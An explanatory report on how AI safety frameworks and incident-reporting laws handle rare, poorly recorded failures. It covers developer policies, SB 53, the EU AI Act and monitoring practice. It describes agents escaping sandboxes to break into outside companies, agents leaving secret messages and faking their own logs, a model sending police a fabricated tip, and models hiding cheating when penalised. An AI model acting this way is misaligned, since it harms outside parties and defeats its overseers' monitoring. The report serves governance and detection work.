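# Designing AI safety frameworks that learn from rare, poorly recorded failures

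## Safety frameworks and the problem of rare, hidden failures

A safety framework is a set of written rules stating which safeguards, pauses or reports a developer or regulator of advanced AI requires in response to particular test results and events. One of the earliest is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which was first issued in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, the original policy matched levels of model capability to the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Other developers wrote similar documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI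 models, lists their shared features, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, oversight from inside and outside the company, and a procedure for updating the policy. GovAI also traces laws in California, New York and the European Union to these company documents.

Updating a safety framework is the difficult part. The aviation and nuclear power industries improved their rules by recording and studying accidents. But serious AI failures are rare, people miss many of the lesser ones, and the records that exist are often impossible to compare.

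### How a framework works in late 2026

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

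OpenAI first applied the Critical rule to a model in 2026. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With suitable tools and access, the model could find previously unknown vulnerabilities in many hardened systems and develop attacks on them without a human directing every step. That finding triggered the requirement for stronger safeguards. The same month, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. It has also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that a model now has to pass a safety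 review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the new monitoring required about 20% extra computing. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and that the company was still working on a framework for this.

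California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, bases its reporting duty on events, whereas OpenAI's thresholds are based on capability. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident", which the statute defines narrowly, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). New York has since adopted the same definition. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices line up with the Californian act and with the code of practice under the EU AI Act. That document depends on legal thresholds for computing power. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework does not, and that it may define catastrophic risk differently. One model can therefore fall under two sets of rules, and an event that matters under one may not matter under the other.

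Outside assessors think these documents are weak. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to early June, and no company's safety framework earned better than a B-minus. The institute found that the frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority, and it urged OpenAI to stop letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

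Anthropic's partial reply about the missing numbers is that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Both sides have a point. A developer can take a numerical threshold for capability from a test score, but setting a numerical limit on acceptable failure requires knowing roughly how often the system fails.

### The basic terms

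Suppose a developer runs an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment that should have no route to the internet. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks through a limit set on it, such as the agent reaching an outside server. A *near miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, such as the agent finding an open route and trying an address that happens to be dead. A *hazard* is a standing condition that could lead to an incident, whether or not anything has happened yet, such as the route an engineer left open.

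*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred, such as the number of runs, or agent-hours, while the route stood open. The *detection rate* is the share of failures that occurred which someone noticed and recorded. These quantities fit together in one line:

expected number of recorded failures = failure rate × exposure × detection rate

If an agent escapes once in 100,000 runs and staff catch half of all escapes, a developer that carries out 400,000 runs will have four escapes on average and record two of them.

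A system can have many hazards even if it has had no incidents. Late in 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. An AI agent could probably have exploited only a fraction of these issues, but an incident count would not have revealed any of them.

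### Four difficulties

Serious failures are rare, so counting them provides little information about whether a safeguard works. Suppose a developer has one serious breach a year on average, then adds a safeguard that halves the rate. If breaches occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a breach-free year rises from about 37% (e<sup>−1</sup>) to about 61% (e<sup>−0.5</sup>). A breach-free year is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with the safeguard as without it, which is weak evidence for keeping the safeguard and even weaker evidence for relaxing other protections because of it.

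Failures are also hard to observe, sometimes even for the people closest to them. An episode at Anthropic in autumn 2026 illustrates the problem, although it concerned a crossed threshold and not an incident. The company's policy contains a threshold for AI research that AI speeds up. Anthropic can treat it as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the company's stock-market prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might identify a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened to it before, which UA.News also reported in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on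 its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

Even experts with access to the data could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated from the company's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. But most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

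More ordinary failures also go unnoticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, where people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The total does not include failures that neither people nor monitors noticed.

People notice other failures but record them badly. The European Commission's reporting template has a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't define the term. One company may enter the day its engineers fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped, so nobody can compare how long the two incidents lasted. There is also no agreed rule for counting repeats. If the same fault recurs forty times, one developer may log forty incidents and another a single incident with a note attached, and both practices would be defensible.

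The last difficulty is that models change every few months, so old records may describe a different system. METR's November report on Anthropic, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, lists three unreleased models whose training runs finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. A failure rate averaged over those months could combine several systems without accurately describing any of them. The rules also change. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

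Fixing one of these difficulties tends to make another worse. Pooling several years of records gives more events to count, but the older ones come from models that nobody runs any more. Counting near misses also adds events, but people probably overlook near misses more often than actual harm, so the total depends more heavily on a detection rate that the developer may not know.

### Two views of a rare event

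Organisations had to learn from rare events long before AI. *Experiencing the Improbable* (Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, 2009) describes two ways of understanding a rare event. In the frequency view, people estimate the event's probability, usually from how often it has happened. In the interpretive view, they try to make sense of it as a single case, and what they learn depends on which features stand out to them.

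OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach followed the interpretive view. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It restructured its research systems and now considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. None of these decisions required an estimate of how often agents escape. Someone who took the frequency view would have asked how many comparable runs had passed without a breach. With one event and a large, possibly uncertain number of runs, they would have found a very wide range of possible rates.

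Both views can mislead. People who interpret a single case may focus on its most vivid feature and close that gap while a more common one stays open. People who insist on counting may wait years for enough events, by which time the models have changed. It seems sensible for framework designers to use the two approaches for different purposes. One well-understood case can prove that a defence fails under certain conditions, which is reason enough to add another layer. But it cannot establish how often the defence fails, and a developer needs at least a bound on that rate before relying on the defence to justify a release.

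### What public databases contain

If each developer sees only a few failures, pooling them across developers seems an obvious solution. In 2018, Sean McGregor began work on what became the AI Incident Database, using aviation as his model. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for reports of harm from AI. McGregor's database and another repository, AIAAIC, both take submissions from the public.

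AI incident databases count different things. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms, the OECD's definition of an incident requires that harm has occurred, and AIAAIC covers events that have become public and that cause or could cause harm. There is therefore no single total for AI incidents. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but its editors have not applied any of them to every entry.

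AI incident records mostly cover failures that reached the press or prompted someone to write a report. McGregor (2026) gives examples in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*: a camera system that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate, deepfaked faces that passed a bank-style identity check, and a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide. An agent's escape from a sandbox inside a company will usually go unrecorded unless the company discloses it. Near misses are also scarce in these records because AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them. News stories about a failure seldom mention how many uses of the same system went well, so the records lack data on exposure.

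McGregor hoped that companies would share their own records, but after eight years they largely have not. He blames liability. If a company writes a frank account of how its product caused harm, a court can order the company to hand it over, and a plaintiff's lawyer can use it against them. The companies, which understand the failures best, therefore have the strongest reason not to describe them. Many instead keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes but aren't labelled as records of harm.

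All this makes trends in the databases misleading. A database could gain 100 entries one year and 300 the next with no change in the failure rate, if the use of AI doubled and reporters and volunteers caught 15% of failures instead of 10%. Detection can easily shift by that much. The AI Incident Database runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions, and one notorious case can prompt journalists to look for others.

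Incident counts can also err in the opposite direction. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand more lawsuits awaiting the outcome. If verdicts like that persuade companies to write less down, the number of recorded failures could fall while the real number rises. McGregor believes that AI products are broadly getting safer and that incident reporting is the best way to demonstrate it. Reporting could demonstrate this only if the people who keep the records also track exposure and have some idea of the detection rate. For now, the databases are better evidence that a kind of failure can happen than of how often it does.

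### The order of work

Under these conditions, a designer does best to take the tasks in order, because most of them depend on the results of an earlier one. Reporting rules come first because they determine which events people record. The next task is to detect failures and record them in a form that others can compare. Investigators can then work out why a single failure happened, and statisticians can estimate, or at least bound, the failure rate from the counts and the exposure. Where accidents have provided too little evidence, developers have to produce their own by measuring rare model behaviour directly and testing safeguards in severe scenarios. The remaining uncertainty determines how large a buffer to keep between the present state and the point of danger. Revising the rules comes last, but the designer should decide well beforehand how many failures, and of what kind, will force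 a revision.

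## Deciding which events must be reported, and to whom

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. California's SB 53 was already in force, but a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The two jurisdictions define a reportable event differently, and the differences illustrate most of the choices a designer faces.

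### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or to serious harm to property or the environment. Two separate duties use this definition, and they apply to different companies.

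Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls. The provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before those dates.

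Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

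The five-day category matters most for escaped agents. It covers cyberattacks involving the model and cases where a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, which National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises:

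- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. MultiState (2025) gives the threshold for "catastrophic" as injury to 50 or more people or $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

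Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority appropriate to the danger, according to LexBlog. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in known damage, so it does not fit the first three categories. It is less clear whether it fits the fourth. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* was therefore wrong to say that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In late August, METR reported that the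 agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks closer to the fourth category than anything the official described at the hearing, although someone would still have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. When Mission Local asked in September, the Office of Emergency Services said only that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

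Developers classify their own incidents first, so a reporting threshold like "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves the decision largely to a company that would rather not report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare, describes a loophole in data breach reporting. Some state laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

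SB 53 has a narrow reach partly because legislators compromised with its opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company met the threat-level thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. OpenAI now wants the law strengthened. It has asked for mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

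New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition of an incident but sets a shorter deadline. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they determine, or have good reason to believe, that it has occurred. The shorter deadline won't help with events that fall below California's threshold, because they will fall below New York's too. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that Illinois has also drawn on California's model. They argue that California still needs to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

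All these reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of the event, which can be long after it happens. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* cites a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. A report on day 73 would have counted as prompt under a rule that starts the deadline at discovery.

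### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The document uses the term "SI control incidents" because, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".

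Under the definition the National Law Review sets out, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, and they serve to define the task or keep humans in charge. A near miss is a case where no incident followed, but the risk of one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. The agencies' examples go beyond hacking to include unauthorised payments, contact with outsiders and use of physical machinery.

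Federal cybersecurity law defines an incident as something that happens to a computer system or its information, but in a control incident the AI system itself causes the problem. According to the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) summary of filings to NIST, Anthropic and Microsoft both said that the existing definitions did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

The word "uninstructed" is a problem because the agencies count an action as instructed if any adversary directed it, for instance through a prompt injection, which hides commands in material the agent reads. Suppose an agent opens a web page during a test and then breaks into the company that hosts it. This is a control incident if the agent chose to do it in pursuit of its task, but not if hidden text on the page told it to, even though the victim suffers the same intrusion. In the TechRadar article, a co-founder of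 the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves out many of the events that outside companies should worry about. He sells protection against them, but his reading of the definition is correct.

Distinguishing between a hijacked agent and one that oversteps by itself is useful for research because the two need different remedies. But it makes a poor reporting trigger, since the developer may need weeks to learn which one occurred. A rule based on something immediately visible, such as an agent reaching a system outside its permitted boundary, would let the developer report first and determine the cause afterwards.

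### Three events under five sets of rules

Suppose three events involve one developer's models. In the first, an agent breaks into an outside company on its own initiative during a hacking test, and nobody is hurt. In the second, a monitor blocks an identical attempt before it leaves the developer's network. In the third, a customer uses the developer's model in a system that ranks emergency calls, the system ranks a heart attack as minor, and the caller dies.

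| Rules | Breach during a test | Blocked attempt | Death linked to a deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (once the high-risk rules apply) | No. The model under test is not a high-risk system on the market. | No | Yes. The system's provider has up to 10 days to tell the national authority. |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Probably. The developer has up to five days to tell the AI Office. | No | Yes, if a model with systemic risk contributed. The developer has up to 10 days. |
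| California, SB 53 | No, on the state's reading of the Hugging Face breach | No, unless the agent also deceived the developer in the way the law describes | Probably not. A bad ranking is hard to call a loss of control. |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California. A qualifying event would have a 72-hour limit. |
| US voluntary practices | Control incident. The agencies invite a report. | Near miss. The agencies invite a report. | No. The system did its assigned task badly. |

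No row in the table covers all three events. The EU rules cover the death well and, through the Code, probably the breach. The American practices cover the breach and the blocked attempt, but are voluntary. No binding rule in the table covers the blocked attempt, even though it may provide nearly the same information about the agent as the breach.

The definition of a near miss is also ambiguous. An agent that defeats one control before a second stops it has arguably "compromised" the first, so one developer might log an incident where another logs a near miss. A framework that adopts these definitions should specify which control has to fail for an event to count as an incident.

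### Narrow scope or near misses too

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argues for narrow reporting duties. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the Hugging Face breach, it warns that broad definitions would generate so many reports that officials would miss the important ones. Companies would also interpret vague criteria differently, making the reports hard to compare. The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing, and fears that a broad mandate would discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. The expert report behind California's law also favoured starting with a narrow definition.

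The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have a stake in which events must be reported. But the worry about volume has independent support from Wei and Heim, who caution that a threshold set too low can overwhelm a system with reports that may not be useful.

GovAI argued for broader duties in September. It pointed out that the public had learned of the recent breaches from independent researchers, government evaluators, the victims and the developers' own disclosures, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It made seven recommendations:

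1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent responsible.
5. Specify which data developers have to preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
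7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation has the strongest evidence behind it. California's definitions mostly require an injury before an event must be reported, while the events of 2026 happened in tests and harmed other companies' systems. Extending the reporting duty to breaches of outside systems, whatever stage the model had reached, would not create an unmanageable number of reports. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and its author puts the true figure above 80. The higher figure works out to about 20 a month.

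The number of near misses is much harder to predict, because it depends on what counts as one. An agent can make thousands of blocked network requests in an afternoon, most of them trivial. A workable mandate might cover only cases where a single working safeguard kept the agent from reaching an outside system. Developers could record the rest themselves and share summaries.

### The ratio of 300 to one

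Advocates of near-miss reporting often quote a ratio of 300 near misses for each event that causes harm. Wei and Heim give it as "up to 300 times", citing a 2001 review of patient safety by Shojania and colleagues. The medical figure may well come from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and wrote in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody.

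Nobody has been able to re-examine the files behind Heinrich's ratio. Later safety specialists, notably Fred Manuele, have rejected both the idea of a fixed ratio and many managers' conclusion that reducing minor accidents would reduce deaths in proportion. Minor and fatal accidents often have different causes, so a factory can halve its sprained ankles without reducing the risk of a boiler explosion.

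Few people dispute that near misses outnumber harm. One hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found that 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and under 1% did major harm. There were therefore between four and five harmless reports for each harmful one, but more than 80 for each case of major harm. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as harm, and also on what hospital staff choose to report.

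This uncertainty affects how many staff a regulator needs. If developers had five reportable breaches a year between them, the hospital study's lower ratio would imply 20-odd near misses and Heinrich's would imply 1,500. One analyst could read 20-odd reports, but 1,500 would need a department. A regulator would do better to count near misses in a year-long pilot than to rely on either ratio.

The more important lesson from Heinrich's critics is that a developer can learn about serious breaches from a blocked attempt only if a serious breach would follow the same path. A framework should therefore favour near misses that share a path with the worst outcomes and spend little effort on the rest.

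### Mandatory and voluntary reporting

Mandates bring in reports that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the US drug and device regulator's central database because the law requires them to. The threat of exposure may also make companies more careful. After states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average.

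However, mandates usually cover only severe harm, and they work badly when their terms are vague. US car makers exploited unclear rules on which defect documents they had to hand over. They denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same fault.

Voluntary systems can capture less severe events, but only if people trust them, because a company that expects to be fined for what it reports will report less. Wei and Heim distinguish between learning from failures and holding someone accountable for them. They found that few systems manage both, and they suggest building a separate system for each. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly proposes a mandatory scheme for covered incidents, a voluntary one for everything else, a channel for the public, and an independent agency to investigate significant cases.

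Using several reporting channels also catches more events. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7%. AI incidents also need several channels, because a developer may see an agent's actions while only the victim can see the damage. Members of the public rarely go to the government first. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. A developer is therefore likely to learn of many failures through its own complaints channel before any regulator does.

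### What aviation offers people who report

Aviation has the most admired voluntary reporting scheme. Since 1975, pilots, controllers and others have been able to send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system instead of the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and has no power over airlines or pilots. The system had received more than two million reports by 2023, an average of over 40,000 a year.

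The arrangement gives pilots some protection from penalties in exchange for reports. Suppose a pilot drifts from the assigned altitude by mistake and reports it to NASA within ten days. NASA removes the identifying details and returns a dated receipt. The FAA cannot use the report against the pilot. It may still learn of the error from radar and find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot produces the receipt.

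This protection covers only inadvertent errors. The FAA offers no waiver if the case involves an accident, a crime or a pilot's lack of competence, or if it has found the same pilot in violation within the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes also lose their confidentiality.

Applied to AI, the same terms would protect the developer of the agent whose attempt a monitor blocked. They would probably not protect a developer whose agent had already broken into another company, which is much closer to an accident. This distinction seems sensible because it encourages early warnings without letting a developer escape the consequences of harm it has already caused.

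But copying the aviation scheme doesn't guarantee the same results. NASA also runs a reporting scheme for American railways, modelled on the aviation one, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that an AI scheme would do better without changes. Developers compete fiercely and guard technical information, incidents cut across many industries, and AI has almost no labour unions like those that help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

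Pilots and AI developers also differ in what they gain by reporting. A pilot values the receipt because the FAA can take away a pilot's licence. An AI developer that has a near miss usually faces no penalty from a regulator, so a promise to waive one gives it little reason to report. Developers fear lawsuits more, and a safe harbour for AI would have to address those to change anyone's behaviour. Individuals may be easier to persuade than companies. If engineers could report near misses directly to a neutral body and were protected against dismissal, they would not have to wait for their employers to join a scheme.

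### Recipients, secrecy and safe harbours

How freely people report depends partly on who receives the reports. Wei and Heim found that agencies without regulatory power generally run non-punitive systems aimed at learning, while regulators usually receive mandatory reports. A regulator may have a reason to discourage reports if it thinks they will reflect badly on its work.

The October practices only partly follow this pattern. They ask developers to meet any legal duties first, then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NIST sets standards and has no power to punish developers. The NSA is an intelligence agency, and some companies may hesitate to send it accounts of new ways to break into computers. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency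 Services and the Attorney General brings any penalty case, but the two offices are less separate than NASA and the FAA. The Attorney General has also announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, so even an event below the reporting threshold can bring legal trouble.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state will publish an anonymous, aggregated summary each year, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Confidentiality encourages candour, but other developers then learn of a new failure months later and without the technical detail they would need to prevent it. The summary may also be uninformative, because there are so few frontier developers that any useful description of a single escape could reveal whose model it was. If reporters are anonymous even to the recipient, investigators can't go back and ask them questions.

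A safe harbour limits what others may do with the information. McGregor attributed companies' silence to the risk that plaintiffs could use the companies' own accounts against them. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* accordingly recommends that a reporting law protect developers from liability arising from their participation. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests that developers pay a kind of bond before they join and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

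Protecting reports could let a careless company avoid responsibility by reporting its own failures. Aviation addressed this by restricting how the report could be used while leaving the underlying facts open to others. A similar law for AI could let Hugging Face sue over an intrusion and prove it from its own server logs, but not quote the developer's report in court. Legislators would also have to decide whether the protection still applies if a report is late or contains a false statement. GovAI's preference for pilot programs is reasonable because nobody yet knows how much more developers would disclose if their reports were protected.

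### Sharing between companies and governments

Reports to a government help other developers only if someone passes the lessons on. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it describes none of them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. An agent's unprompted escape is also hard to place in the agreement's three categories, which mainly cover model capabilities and attacks on models.

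The Forum rightly points out that companies would tell competitors less about weaknesses if doing so triggered a duty to report them to a regulator. A mandate should therefore depend only on the event itself, whether or not the developer has discussed it with others. The Forum also warns against deadlines too short for a company to find the root cause. A brief first notice followed by a fuller account, which is already the EU's approach, solves most of that problem.

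Victims need information sooner than competitors or regulators do, but they often have to wait for it. The October practices call on developers to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those it used only to reach another target. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. A rule that set a 15-day deadline for telling the regulator but none for telling the victim would put the wrong party first, since the victim is the one who can change the stolen passwords.

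The United States has no general federal duty to report such events. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, who asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST now plans to revise its main guide to incident response. It is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended behaviour, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports. It also plans to examine what AI incident reports need to contain. NIST's plans cover only guidance, but a Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The bill would not apply to a developer that sells only to the public.

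A federal standard could still change which reports California receives. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a designated federal reporting standard in place of the state's own. If the federal government adopted the October definition of a control incident and made reporting mandatory, the office could accept that standard and obtain reports of breaches like the one at Hugging Face. It would have good reason not to do so if the federal standard were narrower than SB 53.

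## Detecting failures and keeping usable records

A reporting duty only works for events that somebody has noticed. Anthropic found most of the unauthorised actions it disclosed in 2026 by searching old logs, sometimes months after they happened. A framework therefore needs rules on how a developer looks for failures, what it writes down and how long it keeps the evidence.

### How failures come to light

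Developers usually run automated monitors in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Fast classifiers (models that sort text into acceptable and suspect) check a system's inputs and outputs while it runs and pass suspect exchanges to slower classifiers that use more computing power. Other monitors periodically search stored logs for patterns that a check on one exchange would miss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a live classifier that alerts a person. The company also extended its monitoring of stored logs to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

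Anthropic adapted the classifier it uses during training so that training would not reward a model for evading it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites evidence for this precaution from an experiment in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour.

People still find many of the failures in generative AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. The records cover services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to the GPT models. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the recorded generative AI incidents, and automated monitors reported the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. Of the incidents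 that monitors reported, 11.0% were false alarms in the generative AI services, compared with 3.8% in the other services. Excluding false alarms from both people and monitors, people reported about 39% of the generative AI incidents.

The sample includes hundreds of thousands of AI incidents, but they all come from one company, which withheld the exact counts. Nearly 46% of the services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of software, so the human share may have fallen since.

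The bigger limitation is the kind of failure studied. Among the severe incidents that the researchers examined closely, 49.8% involved slow or unreliable service, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output, including faulty content filters. A monitor can easily measure a slow response, but it is harder to detect that an agent has sent a form to the wrong website. Monitors would therefore probably do worse on control incidents than they did at Microsoft. People might also do worse, since a test run has no customer to complain.

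Outside victims sometimes see the effect of a failure without recognising the cause. When an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, the website's spam filter caught it, and the police couldn't tell it from other spam until Anthropic told them where it came from. Cloud providers and companies that build products on a model see other parts of a failure, and Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can detect everything.

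### Incidents that surfaced months later

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

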